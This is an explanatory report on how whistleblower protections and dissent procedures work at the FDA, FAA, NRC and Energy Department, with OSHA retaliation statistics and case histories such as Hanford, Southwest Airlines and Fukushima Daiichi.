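Graham and Ross had more legal protection than most drug company employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees and was the first law to use the contributing-factor test, which Congress later extended to nuclear and aviation workers. The act protects a disclosure if the employee reasonably believes it shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who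 suffers retaliation complains to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. If the office does not act within 120 days, the employee can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order reinstatement and back pay.

The clause on public health covers a warning like Graham's. It fits less well when a reviewer only thinks the evidence for a drug is too thin, because the danger is neither clear nor specific. The law also doesn't protect employees for disagreeing with a lawful policy decision, unless they reasonably believe their disclosure reveals something on that list. Since 2012 it has protected scientists who report that someone is suppressing or distorting research, under a similar condition.

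The Office of Special Counsel can also refer a problem to the head of the agency involved, who must investigate it and report back. Arie Menachem, a former FDA safety officer, alleged that officials had softened inspectors' findings at several factories without following the proper procedure. The Special Counsel sent his allegations to the president in March 2021. Whistleblower Network News reported in *FDA Improperly Downplayed Safety Issues at Vaccine Plant, Whistleblower Alleges* that one of the factories was a Merck plant then being converted to help make a COVID-19 vaccine.

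Scientists at the FDA's device centre objected to the approval of medical devices they considered unsafe, and the agency monitored their computers. Pink Sheet's *FDA Spyware Suit* reports that six current and former employees sued in 2012. The Special Counsel concluded that two devices approved over scientists' objections probably posed an imminent risk to the public.

The office's independence is now less certain. President Trump fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, without cause in February 2025, according to POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*. By October 2026 Charles Baldis held the post.

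### Procedures for disagreement

FDA regulations have long let employees put a dissenting memo in the official file. In November 2004, two weeks before Graham testified, the agency announced a formal procedure for handling differences of professional opinion in its drug centre. It adopted one for the whole agency in 2009. A scientist who disagrees with a decision first uses their centre's process, and can then appeal to a board under the FDA's chief scientist. The board advises the commissioner and mainly considers whether the dissenter received a fair hearing.

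Ellis Unger, a senior reviewer, used the FDA's scientific dispute process in 2016 to oppose the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The main study included only 12 boys. The drug increased a missing muscle protein by roughly 0.3 per cent of the normal level, which Unger thought was far too little to help anyone. Janet Woodcock, who ran the drug centre, thought it was reasonably likely to help. The agency's dispute board reviewed the case, and the commissioner, Robert Califf, let Woodcock's decision to approve the drug stand. The FDA then published the memos from both sides.

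Unger lost, though the evidence suggests he may well have been right. A law against retaliation would not have helped him, because nobody had punished him. The procedure required the people who overruled him to give their reasons, and it let doctors and insurers see how weak the evidence for the drug was. The NRC has a comparable procedure for its own staff.

After the Vioxx and Ketek hearings, Congress wrote some of the same principles into the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007. The act changed how the FDA handled dissent and what powers it had over drugs already on sale.

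| Problem before 2007 | What the law changed |
|---|---|
| The FDA had to negotiate with companies over new warnings | It can order a label change |
| Companies often did not finish the safety studies they had promised | The FDA can require studies after approval and fine companies that do not comply |
| The FDA depended on voluntary reports of side effects | It had to build a system to search the health records of 100 million people |
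| Managers could press reviewers to rewrite their reviews | Nobody may alter a scientific review once it is final |
| Disagreements could stay hidden in the file | For new types of drug, the FDA must publish a summary of disagreements within the review team and how it resolved them |
| Managers could hold up a scientist's paper indefinitely | The author may submit the paper, with a disclaimer, if a supervisor has not responded within 30 days |

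### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

On 28 November 2025 Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, wrote in a memo to staff that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 American children. He invited staff who disagreed with his new approach to vaccines to submit "resignation letters" (quoted in IFLScience's *12 Former FDA Heads Call Out FDA's Leaked Memo*). Employees instead told the newsletter Inside Medicine that the agency's own analysis had found between zero and seven such deaths (reported in *Scoop*).

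The staff's review of 96 reported deaths, dated 5 December, became public in 2026, when a senator attached it to a letter. The reviewers judged that vaccination certainly caused none of the deaths, probably caused two, possibly caused five and was unlikely to have caused 62. They could not assess the other 27. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion piece, argues that Prasad turned "possible" into "caused". Tracy Beth Høeg, the FDA official who led the initial analysis, replied in *New information on 10 deaths in children* (2026) that career staff had produced the original count. That may be true, but their finished review did not support Prasad's claim.

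The same staff had recommended a boxed warning, the strongest kind, about rare and sometimes fatal inflammation of the heart. The commissioner, Marty Makary, confirmed the recommendation but said the agency had no plan to follow it, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *This Week*. Yet the FDA's leaders had earlier claimed more deaths than their scientists found.

The FDA also stopped its scientists from publishing reassuring results. In October 2025 officials directed them to withdraw two COVID-19 vaccine studies that journals had accepted, and in February 2026 officials did not approve the submission of abstracts about the shingles vaccine Shingrix, according to ASCP's *FDA Officials Block Publication Of Studies Supporting Safety Of COVID-19, Shingles Vaccines* (2026). The studies drew on millions of patient records and found that serious side effects were very rare. In Jones's *FDA blocked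 publication of COVID, shingles vaccine research findings* (2026), a spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, said the researchers had drawn broad conclusions their data did not support.

That may be a proper reason to ask for changes, but the department gave no details that outsiders could check. If officials never answered the request about the abstracts, the 2007 law allowed the authors to submit them anyway, though few employees would use that right against the people who run their agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Makary about the blocked studies on 12 May, the day Makary resigned.

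Staff have won some disputes since then. Høeg, who had become acting head of the drug centre, repeatedly overruled career scientists who wanted to approve the diabetes drug Tzield for a new use, and did not document her evidence. Her successor, Michael Davis, recorded this in a memo described in BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026). The FDA fired Høeg in May and approved the new use on 12 June. Raw Story's *Scientists rebel over RFK Jr.'s 'unproven' health product access plan* (2026) cites an Associated Press report from October that FDA scientists overwhelmingly opposed a plan by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to widen access to injectable peptide drugs, and that his department had changed tactics.

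The formal procedure would be of limited use in such disputes because the commissioner has the last word. Califf told CBS News that commissioners traditionally had no role in decisions about individual products unless someone appealed. The procedure depends on the commissioner coming to a dispute from outside, which doesn't happen when the policy comes from the commissioner or the health secretary. On 30 November Kennedy made an ally, Sara Brenner, acting FDA commissioner, so a scientist's appeal against his peptide policy would go to her.

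## How often do these laws and reporting channels succeed?

Ellis Unger may have been right about the muscular dystrophy drug, but he lost his appeal inside the FDA. Colin DeBuse won his case against Nicholas Air and collected about $2,700. Whether either outcome counts as a success depends on what the law or procedure was for. The aim might be to restore the worker's job and lost pay, to get a hazard confirmed and fixed, or to make colleagues more willing to speak up next time. There are decent figures on workers' claims, partial ones on hazards, and very little data on willingness to speak up.

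### Retaliation complaints at OSHA

OSHA publishes the outcomes of its retaliation investigations under each law. As of May 2026, the latest figures were for fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023. Too few aviation and nuclear workers complain for one year's results to mean much, so the table adds up six years. No retaliation law is specific to drug workers, so the table includes the laws for food workers and listed companies instead.

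| Outcome, fiscal 2018 to 2023 | Aviation (AIR21) | Nuclear (Section 211) | Food | Listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found retaliation | 13 (2.7%) | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (0.5%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settled | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) | 73 (19%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) | 233 (62%) | 466 (58%) |
| Withdrawn | 60 (12%) | 17 (11%) | 61 (16%) | 83 (10%) |
| Moved to federal court | No such right | 6 (4%) | 7 (2%) | 89 (11%) |
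| Total | 484 | 159 | 376 | 803 |

OSHA found retaliation in about one aviation case in 37 and one nuclear case in 80. Most workers who got anything got it through settlements, which outnumbered findings of retaliation by about six to one in aviation and more than twenty to one in nuclear power. OSHA counts both findings and settlements as positive outcomes for the worker, which gives a success rate of 19 per cent in aviation and 28 per cent in nuclear power.

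Counting every settlement as a success is generous. A settlement might give a mechanic her job back with two years' pay, or it might give her $5,000 and a neutral reference. Both count the same in the statistics, and the terms are usually private.

Findings of retaliation have become rarer. From fiscal 2005 to March 2012, OSHA found retaliation in 1.9 per cent of cases under all its whistleblower laws combined. From fiscal 2018 to 2023 the share was 1.1 per cent, while the share that settled rose from 22 to 24 per cent.

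The table leaves out people whose complaints OSHA never took up. In fiscal 2025 OSHA opened cases on 3,352 of the 14,125 complaints it received. Many of the rest concerned matters outside the laws it enforces, but some came from people who had a real grievance and missed a deadline.

It also covers only the first stage. Only a minority of workers get to a hearing, where a judge can reach the opposite result, as one did for the pilot Jones.

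The best-known study of both stages, Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), examined all of the more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the first three years of the law protecting whistleblowers at listed companies. Employees won 3.6 per cent of cases at OSHA and 6.5 per cent before the department's judges. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied it, so some of the losing claims may have deserved to win.

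Those were the law's early years, but OSHA's later figures show no sign that officials improved with practice. Excluding settlements, withdrawals and cases that moved to court, OSHA found for the employee in nine of 475 cases under the same law from fiscal 2018 to 2023, or about 2 per cent. The equivalent figure for aviation is just under 4 per cent.

### How long the cases take

OSHA has 60 days to investigate a complaint under AIR21 and 30 days under Section 211. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (2021) sampled cases from the OSHA region that covers California, Arizona, Nevada and Hawaii. OSHA had missed the legal deadline in 88 per cent of them, by an average of 634 days. An aviation case delayed that long would have taken nearly two years to get through this first stage.

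That region was probably worse than most. It had an unusually heavy caseload, and the auditors were there to investigate alleged misconduct, though they found no evidence of it. But delay was a national problem. Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit* reports that investigations closed in early 2020 had taken 279 days on average, up from 238 in an audit five years earlier. The audit behind the 2020 figure, also by the Department of Labor OIG, noted that OSHA was already struggling to finish on time before the pandemic brought more complaints.

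In fiscal 2025, special OSHA teams worked through the oldest cases, and the average age of an open case fell from 187 days to 151. These averages cover all of OSHA's laws and measure how long unfinished cases have been open, so they are not comparable with the 279 days.

OSHA did this while its whistleblower program shrank from 145 staff in 2023 to 114 in 2025. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, OSHA proposed to keep only the general workplace-safety statute and move its other 24 whistleblower laws, including AIR21 and Section 211, to a new Office of Civil Rights. It said those laws slowed down its other cases. Under the proposal, the program would lose 38 more positions.

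The whole process can take far longer than the investigation, as it did for John Barnett and DeBuse. Nearly five years passed between DeBuse's first win before a judge and the end of the company's appeals.

### The NRC's own retaliation cases

Nuclear workers can also take a retaliation claim to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, 41 per cent of reactor workers' claims passed the agency's first test in 2024, up from 39 per cent in 2023. By 30 April 2025 the NRC had upheld none of the retaliation claims made in 2024.

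That zero is less informative than it seems, because the NRC had closed only 26 per cent of the claims that warranted investigation. In 83 per cent of those closed cases, the worker had withdrawn after the NRC offered mediation or an investigation. So roughly one in five workers with a plausible claim had already dropped it. Some may have found another job or reached a private deal, and others may have realised that the company would learn their names.

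Mediation led to few settlements in 2024. The NRC offered it in 18 cases, and both sides agreed to try it in eight. By April 2025, one of the eight had settled, on a claim that dated from before 2024, and two were still open. Historically, about half of mediated cases have settled.

The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* is the likeliest source for how many retaliation claims the NRC upholds, but it does not give that number. The office opened 23 retaliation investigations that year and closed 25, and it finished all its investigations, of every kind, within 12 months. Earlier annual reports gave the number of investigations that confirmed wrongdoing, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise*. The 2025 report describes five significant investigations, none of which concerned retaliation.

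The NRC proposed no fines against reactor operators in 2025, for retaliation or anything else, according to Morgan Lewis. It could still have upheld a retaliation claim, because 79 per cent of its more serious enforcement actions that year were notices of violation without a fine.

The office opened ten retaliation investigations in fiscal 2022 and has opened more each year since, but the annual number is still only a little over half the pre-pandemic average of 40.

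A count of retaliation claims can miss workplaces where people are afraid to raise concerns. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists 88 claims at operating reactors that passed the first test between January 2022 and June 2026, including 12 at the two new Vogtle units. Saint Lucie is not on the list, although its operations department had a chilled work environment.

### How often the hazard turns out to be real

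The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024. Each can contain several concerns, which the agency substantiates if it concludes they were correct. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated an average of about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of those about other users of nuclear materials, such as fuel plants and hospitals. The reactor figure for 2024 was 18 per cent, the lowest in that period.

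Many of the materials allegations come from members of the public who have seen radioactive products, such as gunsights, on sale online, and it is fairly easy to check whether a seller has a licence. It is much harder to establish whether a maintenance crew skipped a step three months ago, so reactor workers are not necessarily less reliable.

The totals also include reports that few people would call whistleblowing. When a company tells the NRC that one of its employees may have deliberately broken a rule, the agency records an allegation. Companies supplied 48 per cent of the concerns about deliberate wrongdoing in 2024 this way. It is impossible to work out from the published figures how often the NRC confirms reports from ordinary workers.

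Substantiated concerns do not always lead to action. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists allegations from outside the agency that led it to cite a violation, issue an order or take a similar step. It lists about 130 at operating reactors from January 2022 to June 2026, or about 29 a year. Four sites, River Bend, Saint Lucie, Columbia and the new Vogtle units, accounted for 38 of them. Several allegations can concern the same problem, so the number of separate hazards was smaller.

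The *Seattle Times* analysed the FAA's reports to Congress and found that the agency received 728 complaints about aircraft safety from 2020 to 2023 and found violations in 8.5 per cent of them, or about 62 (Malone, *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers*). The FAA dismissed nearly four in ten before gathering any facts, usually because the complaint lacked detail or repeated one already under investigation, or because the agency saw no threat to the complainant's job.

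The FAA disputed parts of the analysis, including the number of complaints it investigates, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*. The FAA confirmed a violation in about one in seven of the complaints that were not dismissed early.

The NRC's 22 per cent and the FAA's 8.5 per cent measure different things, so they don't show that the NRC takes workers more seriously than the FAA does. The NRC can substantiate a concern that involves no rule violation, such as a chilled work environment, while the newspaper counted only violations. The NRC's percentage is also a share of concerns, and the FAA's is a share of complaints.

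A complaint that ends without a violation may still have been correct. The FAA closed some investigations into unqualified workers and missing paperwork at Boeing factories, and similar failings contributed to the loss of the door plug in January 2024. The FAA's dismissals of duplicate complaints also make its success rate misleadingly low. If five inspectors report the same forged certificate and the FAA investigates only the first report, the other four count as failures.

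A low percentage of complaints with violations isn't much of a concern if checking a tip costs little compared with missing a real one. If the FAA spent $20,000 on each of 728 complaints, for example, the total would be about $14.6 million, or $235,000 for each of the 62 with a violation. A single airliner costs many times that. Whether the money is well spent depends on how serious the 62 violations were, which the percentages don't show.

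Success rates don't show whether anyone fixed the reported problem. Martin Bickeboeller's complaint about 787 suppliers would count as a success, although he says Boeing later repeated the violations.

### What happened to the drug company relators

The FDA has no counterpart to the NRC's annual report on allegations, so there is no comparable rate for medicines. The closest thing to research on outcomes is a set of interviews with people who had already won.

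For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 of the 42 relators they had identified in major federal cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. Twenty-two of the 26 had been insiders at the company they sued, and 18 of those 22 had first tried to get the problem fixed internally.

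The relators' rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Even so, at least eight of the insiders described the case as financially devastating. Thirteen people reported stress-related health problems, and six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Many thought the money was small for what they had been through, though most still believed they had done the right thing.

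This is useful evidence about what winning is like, but it doesn't show how likely relators are to win, because Kesselheim and colleagues chose only cases that ended in a settlement. Someone like Brook Jackson, whose suit over the vaccine trial failed, could not have been in the sample. The 16 relators who were not interviewed may have had better or worse experiences. The accounts are also self-reported, although relators are unlikely to misremember a divorce or the loss of a house.

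If relators who collected millions describe the experience this way, those who collected nothing probably fared worse. Few employees would feel fully compensated after that, however large the payment.

### Do protections and rewards bring people forward?

All the relators in those interviews said that the prospect of a reward had not motivated them to join the suit. However, a larger study of behaviour suggests that rewards do motivate whistleblowers.

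*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them. The share was 41 per cent in health care, where the False Claims Act offers a reward because the government pays many of the bills, and 14 per cent in other industries. The paper found no sign that rewards had led to a rush of frivolous suits.

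The gap is large, but health care was only a small part of the sample, so the 41 per cent represents perhaps ten employees. Health care also differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. Billing fraud leaves records that many employees can see, whereas often only a few people in the finance department know that a company is inflating its profits. And the study could include only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew and kept quiet.

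The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A biologist may report for reasons of conscience and still need a lawyer who will work for years without pay, and the lawyer cares about the reward. People may also be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they did it for the money. On balance, there is reasonably good evidence that rewards bring out more reports of fraud. The evidence is much weaker for safety hazards in nuclear power, aviation and medicines, because no law specific to those industries pays a reward for reporting a danger that has not cost the government anything.

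There is less evidence that protection against retaliation leads people to speak up. In the fraud study, about four in five of the employees whose names were known said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Many of these cases predate the 2002 law for listed companies, so the figure doesn't measure that law's effect, but it shows what potential whistleblowers expect.

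In December 2020, Congress extended AIR21 to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, covering tens of thousands more workers. Yet OSHA opened fewer aviation cases in each of the next three fiscal years (57, 61 and 64) than in the fiscal year before the change (67). Airline job cuts during the pandemic may have hidden a rise in complaints from the newly covered workers, and some factory workers may not have known about their new right.

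Reports to the FAA about Boeing jumped after the door plug blowout in 2024, although the law had not changed. Employees seem to respond to signs that someone will act at least as much as to their legal rights, though one episode can't prove this.

In nuclear power, the NRC received 40 per cent fewer concerns about chilling effects, in which workers are afraid to speak up, in 2024 than in 2023. The drop does not necessarily mean that fewer workers are afraid, because some may be too afraid to contact the NRC.

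### Why a low win rate settles little

Anyone can file a complaint with OSHA for free and without a lawyer, so the agency receives many weak ones. Some come from people who once raised a safety issue and later lost their jobs for unrelated reasons. If OSHA upheld half of all complaints, it would probably be punishing employers who had done nothing wrong.

Settlements also remove the strongest claims from the cases OSHA decides. Suppose 100 aviation workers complain and 20 of them have good evidence, such as an angry email from a manager. The companies' lawyers see the same evidence and settle with 17. OSHA decides the other 83 cases and finds for the remaining three workers with good evidence. Workers therefore win 3.6 per cent of decided cases, although everyone with good evidence gets something. These invented figures are close to the real ones for AIR21.

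They would look the same, however, if OSHA were missing good claims. In the audit of the western region, 96 per cent of the sampled investigations lacked at least one essential element. An investigator who never interviews the worker's witnesses will dismiss strong complaints along with weak ones, and a worker who expects that may settle for very little. An independent reviewer could tell the two explanations apart by re-examining a sample of dismissed cases, which would be neither difficult nor very expensive.

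Some workers lose their case before one body and win before another. Jason Brock, who worked for the FAA at a Nashville airport, was fired in 2020 after refusing to install runway lights, a job he said he was not qualified to do safely. The FAA's office rejected his complaint. Malone reports that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, later overturned the FAA's decision. The FAA's figures still count his case as a failure.

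Some whistleblowers avoid the official channel because of its reputation. Tom Devine, a lawyer at the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, tells people to stay away from the FAA's program and calls it "a trap". If clients with good lawyers and good evidence take that advice, the program receives weaker complaints and its success rate falls further. Santiago Paredes, a former quality inspector at Spirit AeroSystems, told federal investigators and shareholders who were suing the company about flawed 737 fuselages after he had quit. He bypassed the FAA's whistleblower process, so his report would not be among the 728.

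Deterrence is even harder to see. When a company's lawyer talks a manager out of dismissing an inspector, there is no complaint to count, yet this may be the law's most common success. The drop in nuclear cases OSHA opened, from 31 in fiscal 2018 to 13 in fiscal 2023, could be a sign of deterrence. But plants closed and construction crews left in those years, and some workers may have decided that complaining was not worth the trouble because OSHA upheld only two nuclear complaints in six years.

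Most useful reports never become a legal matter. A Boeing employee reported a skipped 787 test in 2024 without anyone having to sue, and few people who send reports to NASA will ever need AIR21. The laws may help by making people feel safe to report, but a well-run company would probably receive many of these reports anyway.

### What nobody counts

The most important missing number is how many people noticed a hazard and kept quiet. Every figure above covers only cases that someone reported. The NRC comes closest to measuring how many stay quiet when it interviews a plant's workers, but it does so site by site and words its conclusions differently each time, so the results cannot be combined into a national rate. Boeing's authorized representatives and the FAA's safety staff have each answered a survey, but years apart and with different questions. There seems to be no regular survey of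 drug factory workers.

Nobody publishes the value of settlements, not even an average, which would keep individual terms private. No agency checks whether people who win reinstatement are still in the job two years later. If most of them leave within months, reinstatement is in effect severance pay, and the law should value it accordingly.

The records on hazards and the records on retaliation are also kept by different agencies. No published figure shows how many of the roughly 62 people whose complaints led the FAA to find a violation kept their jobs. Without that figure, it is impossible to tell whether being right protects whistleblowers. The FAA could probably work out at least part of the answer from its own files, because it already receives OSHA's findings in AIR21 cases.

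## How much did these regimes depend on a dedicated regulator?

Figures on retaliation complaints to OSHA offer little evidence that whistleblowers need the backing of a licensing authority. Aviation workers did no better than employees of food businesses and listed companies, which need no licence comparable to a reactor's, and nuclear workers did only somewhat better. But these figures cover only compensation, and a regulator may matter more for getting the hazard fixed and for keeping colleagues willing to speak.

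The nuclear industry allows a fairly close comparison, because some of its workers have the protection of Section 211 but no NRC.

### The weapons sites

The Energy Department owns the sites where the United States develops and maintains nuclear weapons, and the sites where it is cleaning up after decades of making them. It hires companies and universities to run them and is also their main safety regulator, with power to fine its contractors. The NRC generally has no authority there, so the department decides whether the work is safe while also being the customer waiting for it.

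An employee of one of these contractors can take a retaliation complaint to the Labor Department, as a reactor worker can, or to the Energy Department's own program, known as Part 708. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well these two options worked. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016) used 87 Part 708 cases from ten large sites and visits to three of them.

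In 20 years the department had acted against contractors for retaliation three times, with a warning letter in 2004 and violation notices in 2005 and 2008. In 2013 it decided that it had lacked the power to issue those notices. Its policy treated retaliation over nuclear safety as a safety violation, but the department had never put the policy through the formal procedure for making a regulation. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had thought the policy was enforceable.

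Part 708 used the contributing-factor test, which formally gave employees the same advantage as reactor workers, but they usually had no lawyer. In a sample of 30 cases, 22 of the whistleblowers appeared to have none, while lawyers prepared 26 of the contractors' replies. The department generally reimbursed a contractor's legal costs unless the contractor lost. Employees who won could not enforce the result. In 1998 a federal court called the rule a "mere milquetoast of a regulation" and declined to make the department enforce its own order that a contractor pay a whistleblower $300,000.

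Employees who were afraid of their employer could report a hazard to the department's employee concerns program, but the department sometimes sent the report back to the employer. At one site it transferred 14 per cent of concerns and referred another 26 per cent, most often because it thought the contractor was better placed to investigate. At another site, a contractor used the Freedom of Information Act to get records of an employee's dealings with the program, then warned its staff at a meeting not to use the program. Reports from that contractor's employees fell sharply. The program's manager at that site told GAO that he would not take his own concerns to it.

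The department also let contractors assess their own workplaces. The company building a waste plant at Hanford, in Washington state, surveyed its employees in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Between 63 and 74 per cent agreed that they could raise concerns without fear, which the company took as good news. When the department's independent reviewers asked the same workforce a similar question, 72 to 80 per cent answered favourably, but the reviewers still marked the subject as needing attention. They were right to do so, because at least one person in five had not answered favourably.

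GAO contrasted this with the NRC's checks on whether workers feel free to speak, but it relied on NRC officials' descriptions of their procedures and did not measure whether reactor workers were more willing to speak. The NRC does not often punish retaliation either, and it withdrew its whole case against the Tennessee Valley Authority. The agencies differ more clearly in how they respond when fear of speaking up goes beyond individual cases. The NRC made workers' willingness to speak a condition of restarting Millstone, and it told Holtec publicly that workers in two departments at Palisades were afraid to speak up. When the Energy Department's contracting officers had similar evidence, they generally imposed no penalty and passed the concern to the contractor.

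The department has since fixed part of this. GAO records that from January 2017 the department could fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety, and that its enforcement staff now review Labor Department complaints every quarter. Ten years later, the department has only partly met the recommendation that an independent party regularly measure employees' willingness to speak up.

### Walter Tamosaitis and Donna Busche

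Hanford made plutonium for nuclear weapons and still holds 56 million gallons of waste in 177 ageing tanks. Bechtel began building a plant in 2001 to turn the waste into glass, with URS as a major subcontractor. Walter Tamosaitis managed research and technology there for URS.

At a meeting of project managers on 1 July 2010, Tamosaitis raised unresolved technical problems, including doubts that the plant could keep the waste properly mixed. Poor mixing might let plutonium and hydrogen gas build up and cause an explosion. He was removed from the project the next day and spent more than a year in a basement office with no meaningful work.

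He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small federal body that advises the energy secretary on the safety of these sites. The board can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or order a change. Its staff interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages. The board's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) found that the project already knew about the issues he raised and was tracking them, so his offence was to keep pressing them when they threatened the schedule. Several witnesses told the board that raising such issues would damage a career.

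The board found that Energy Department officials had contributed to the problem. At a public hearing in October 2010, an expert witness would not endorse the department's figure of 1 centimetre a second for how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air. Particles that settle more slowly travel farther and can reach more people. A 2009 Bechtel study had put the right value for Hanford at between 0.1 and 0.3 centimetres a second. Senior officials rebuked the witness after the session. An independent consultant later reached the same range as Bechtel.

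Donna Busche, who managed environmental and nuclear safety for URS, also testified at the October hearings. *'Ground zero' for whistleblowing?* (Bernton, 2019) reports her account that URS told her not to investigate Tamosaitis's concerns and that the harassment grew after she testified. A consultant whom URS hired to interview her wrote that she was a "lit fuse" and "must not work at Hanford". ExchangeMonitor's *URS Official at Hanford Vit Plant Files Lawsuit Alleging Retaliation* (2014) reports that she complained to the Labor Department, waited more than a year without a result, and used the kick-out right to sue in federal court.

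URS dismissed Donna Busche on 18 February 2014 for "unprofessional conduct" and denied retaliating. The energy secretary's office asked the Department of Energy's inspector general to investigate. Bechtel and URS withheld several thousand documents, citing legal privilege, and the inspector general's *Issues Pertaining to the Termination of Ms. Donna Busche* (2014) reached no conclusion. Both companies' contracts required them to give government auditors even privileged documents, but the department did not enforce this requirement.

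The two of them did better in court. The Ninth Circuit revived Tamosaitis's case in 2014 and held that he was entitled to a jury. Type Investigations' *Hanford Whistleblower Vindicated, Receives $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015) quotes the court's finding of "plenty of evidence" that Bechtel had encouraged URS to remove him because of his reports. URS paid him $4.1 million in August 2015 without admitting wrongdoing. The Labor Department could also help Hanford workers. The Associated Press' *Feds order reinstatement of nuclear whistleblower* describes an order requiring another Hanford contractor to reinstate a dismissed worker and pay $220,000.

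Tamosaitis, Busche and a federal official, Gary Brunson, had meanwhile filed a qui tam suit alleging that Bechtel and URS charged the government for parts and services that fell short of nuclear quality standards. The Justice Department joined part of the case after investigating for more than three years. The companies paid $125 million in 2016 and denied wrongdoing, according to the department's *BNI and URS to Pay $125 Million Resolving Alleged False Claims*.

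The concerns Tamosaitis raised also led the department to order a full-scale test of the mixing system, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. In October 2019 the department still had not resumed work on the part of the plant that would mix the waste, and it planned to start treating some waste by another route.

Hanford therefore suggests that whistleblowers have less protection without a dedicated regulator, but not that they have none. Tamosaitis won compensation and the department took up his concerns, but only after an outside board with no power to punish published its findings. This took five years, and according to the board's evidence, his colleagues learned to keep quiet in that time.

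### When the regulator sided with the company

A separate regulator does not guarantee a better result. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, wrote to the Japanese government about a 1989 inspection. He said his team had found cracks in a steam dryer, which removes moisture from steam before it reaches the turbine, and that the cracks had been left out of the inspection video at the request of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

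Japan had just adopted legal protection for nuclear whistleblowers. The regulator nevertheless gave TEPCO Sugaoka's name and asked the company to investigate instead of sending its own inspectors. General Electric had already dismissed Sugaoka, so he had no job at the plant to lose, but employees who still worked there could see that the regulator might not keep their reports confidential.

Two years passed before the regulator announced, in August 2002, that TEPCO might have falsified records in 29 cases. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks. The regulator had ample power over the company in 2000, but it was part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear energy.

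In the United States, the FAA failed at Southwest Airlines even though its own inspectors had spotted the problem. In March 2007 Southwest told the agency that it had missed mandatory checks for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA lets an airline avoid a penalty for a violation it reports voluntarily, but only if it stops the violation at once. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest accepted the report and let the aircraft keep flying for about another week, during which they made some 1,450 flights. Later checks found cracks in several of the aircraft.

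Bobby Boutris, an FAA inspector, had been raising problems with Southwest's maintenance records since 2003. He and a colleague, Douglas Peters, objected. Managers took Boutris off his Southwest duties based on an unconfirmed complaint. Peters told the House transportation committee on 3 April 2008 that a manager had pointed out a family photograph in his office and hinted that Peters was risking his own job and his wife's.

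Southwest's contact for the principal inspector was a former FAA inspector, which may explain some of the leniency. The FAA also tended to treat airlines as its customers, an attitude that committee members criticised. The FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine a few weeks before the hearing, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. Within days of the hearing, American Airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights to correct wiring after the FAA tightened its checks using powers it already had.

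The FAA inspectors got results by going around their managers, to the Office of Special Counsel and then to Congress. At the FDA, David Graham did much the same over Vioxx, as did the reviewers who fought over Ketek. When a regulator's managers don't want to hear a concern, its staff are in a position like that of any other employees. The problem was different at Boeing, where the FAA had delegated so much of its work that doubts went to the company's own employees.

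### Can the NRC stay independent?

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had five commissioners with fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission's independence has weakened since 2025.

President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving any of those reasons. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent on which other independent agencies had relied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause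 Removal Protections* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown reads it as letting the president remove the heads of many other independent agencies at will (*Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). The NRC's statute lists the same three grounds for removal as the one the Court struck down, so its commissioners would struggle to defend their protection.

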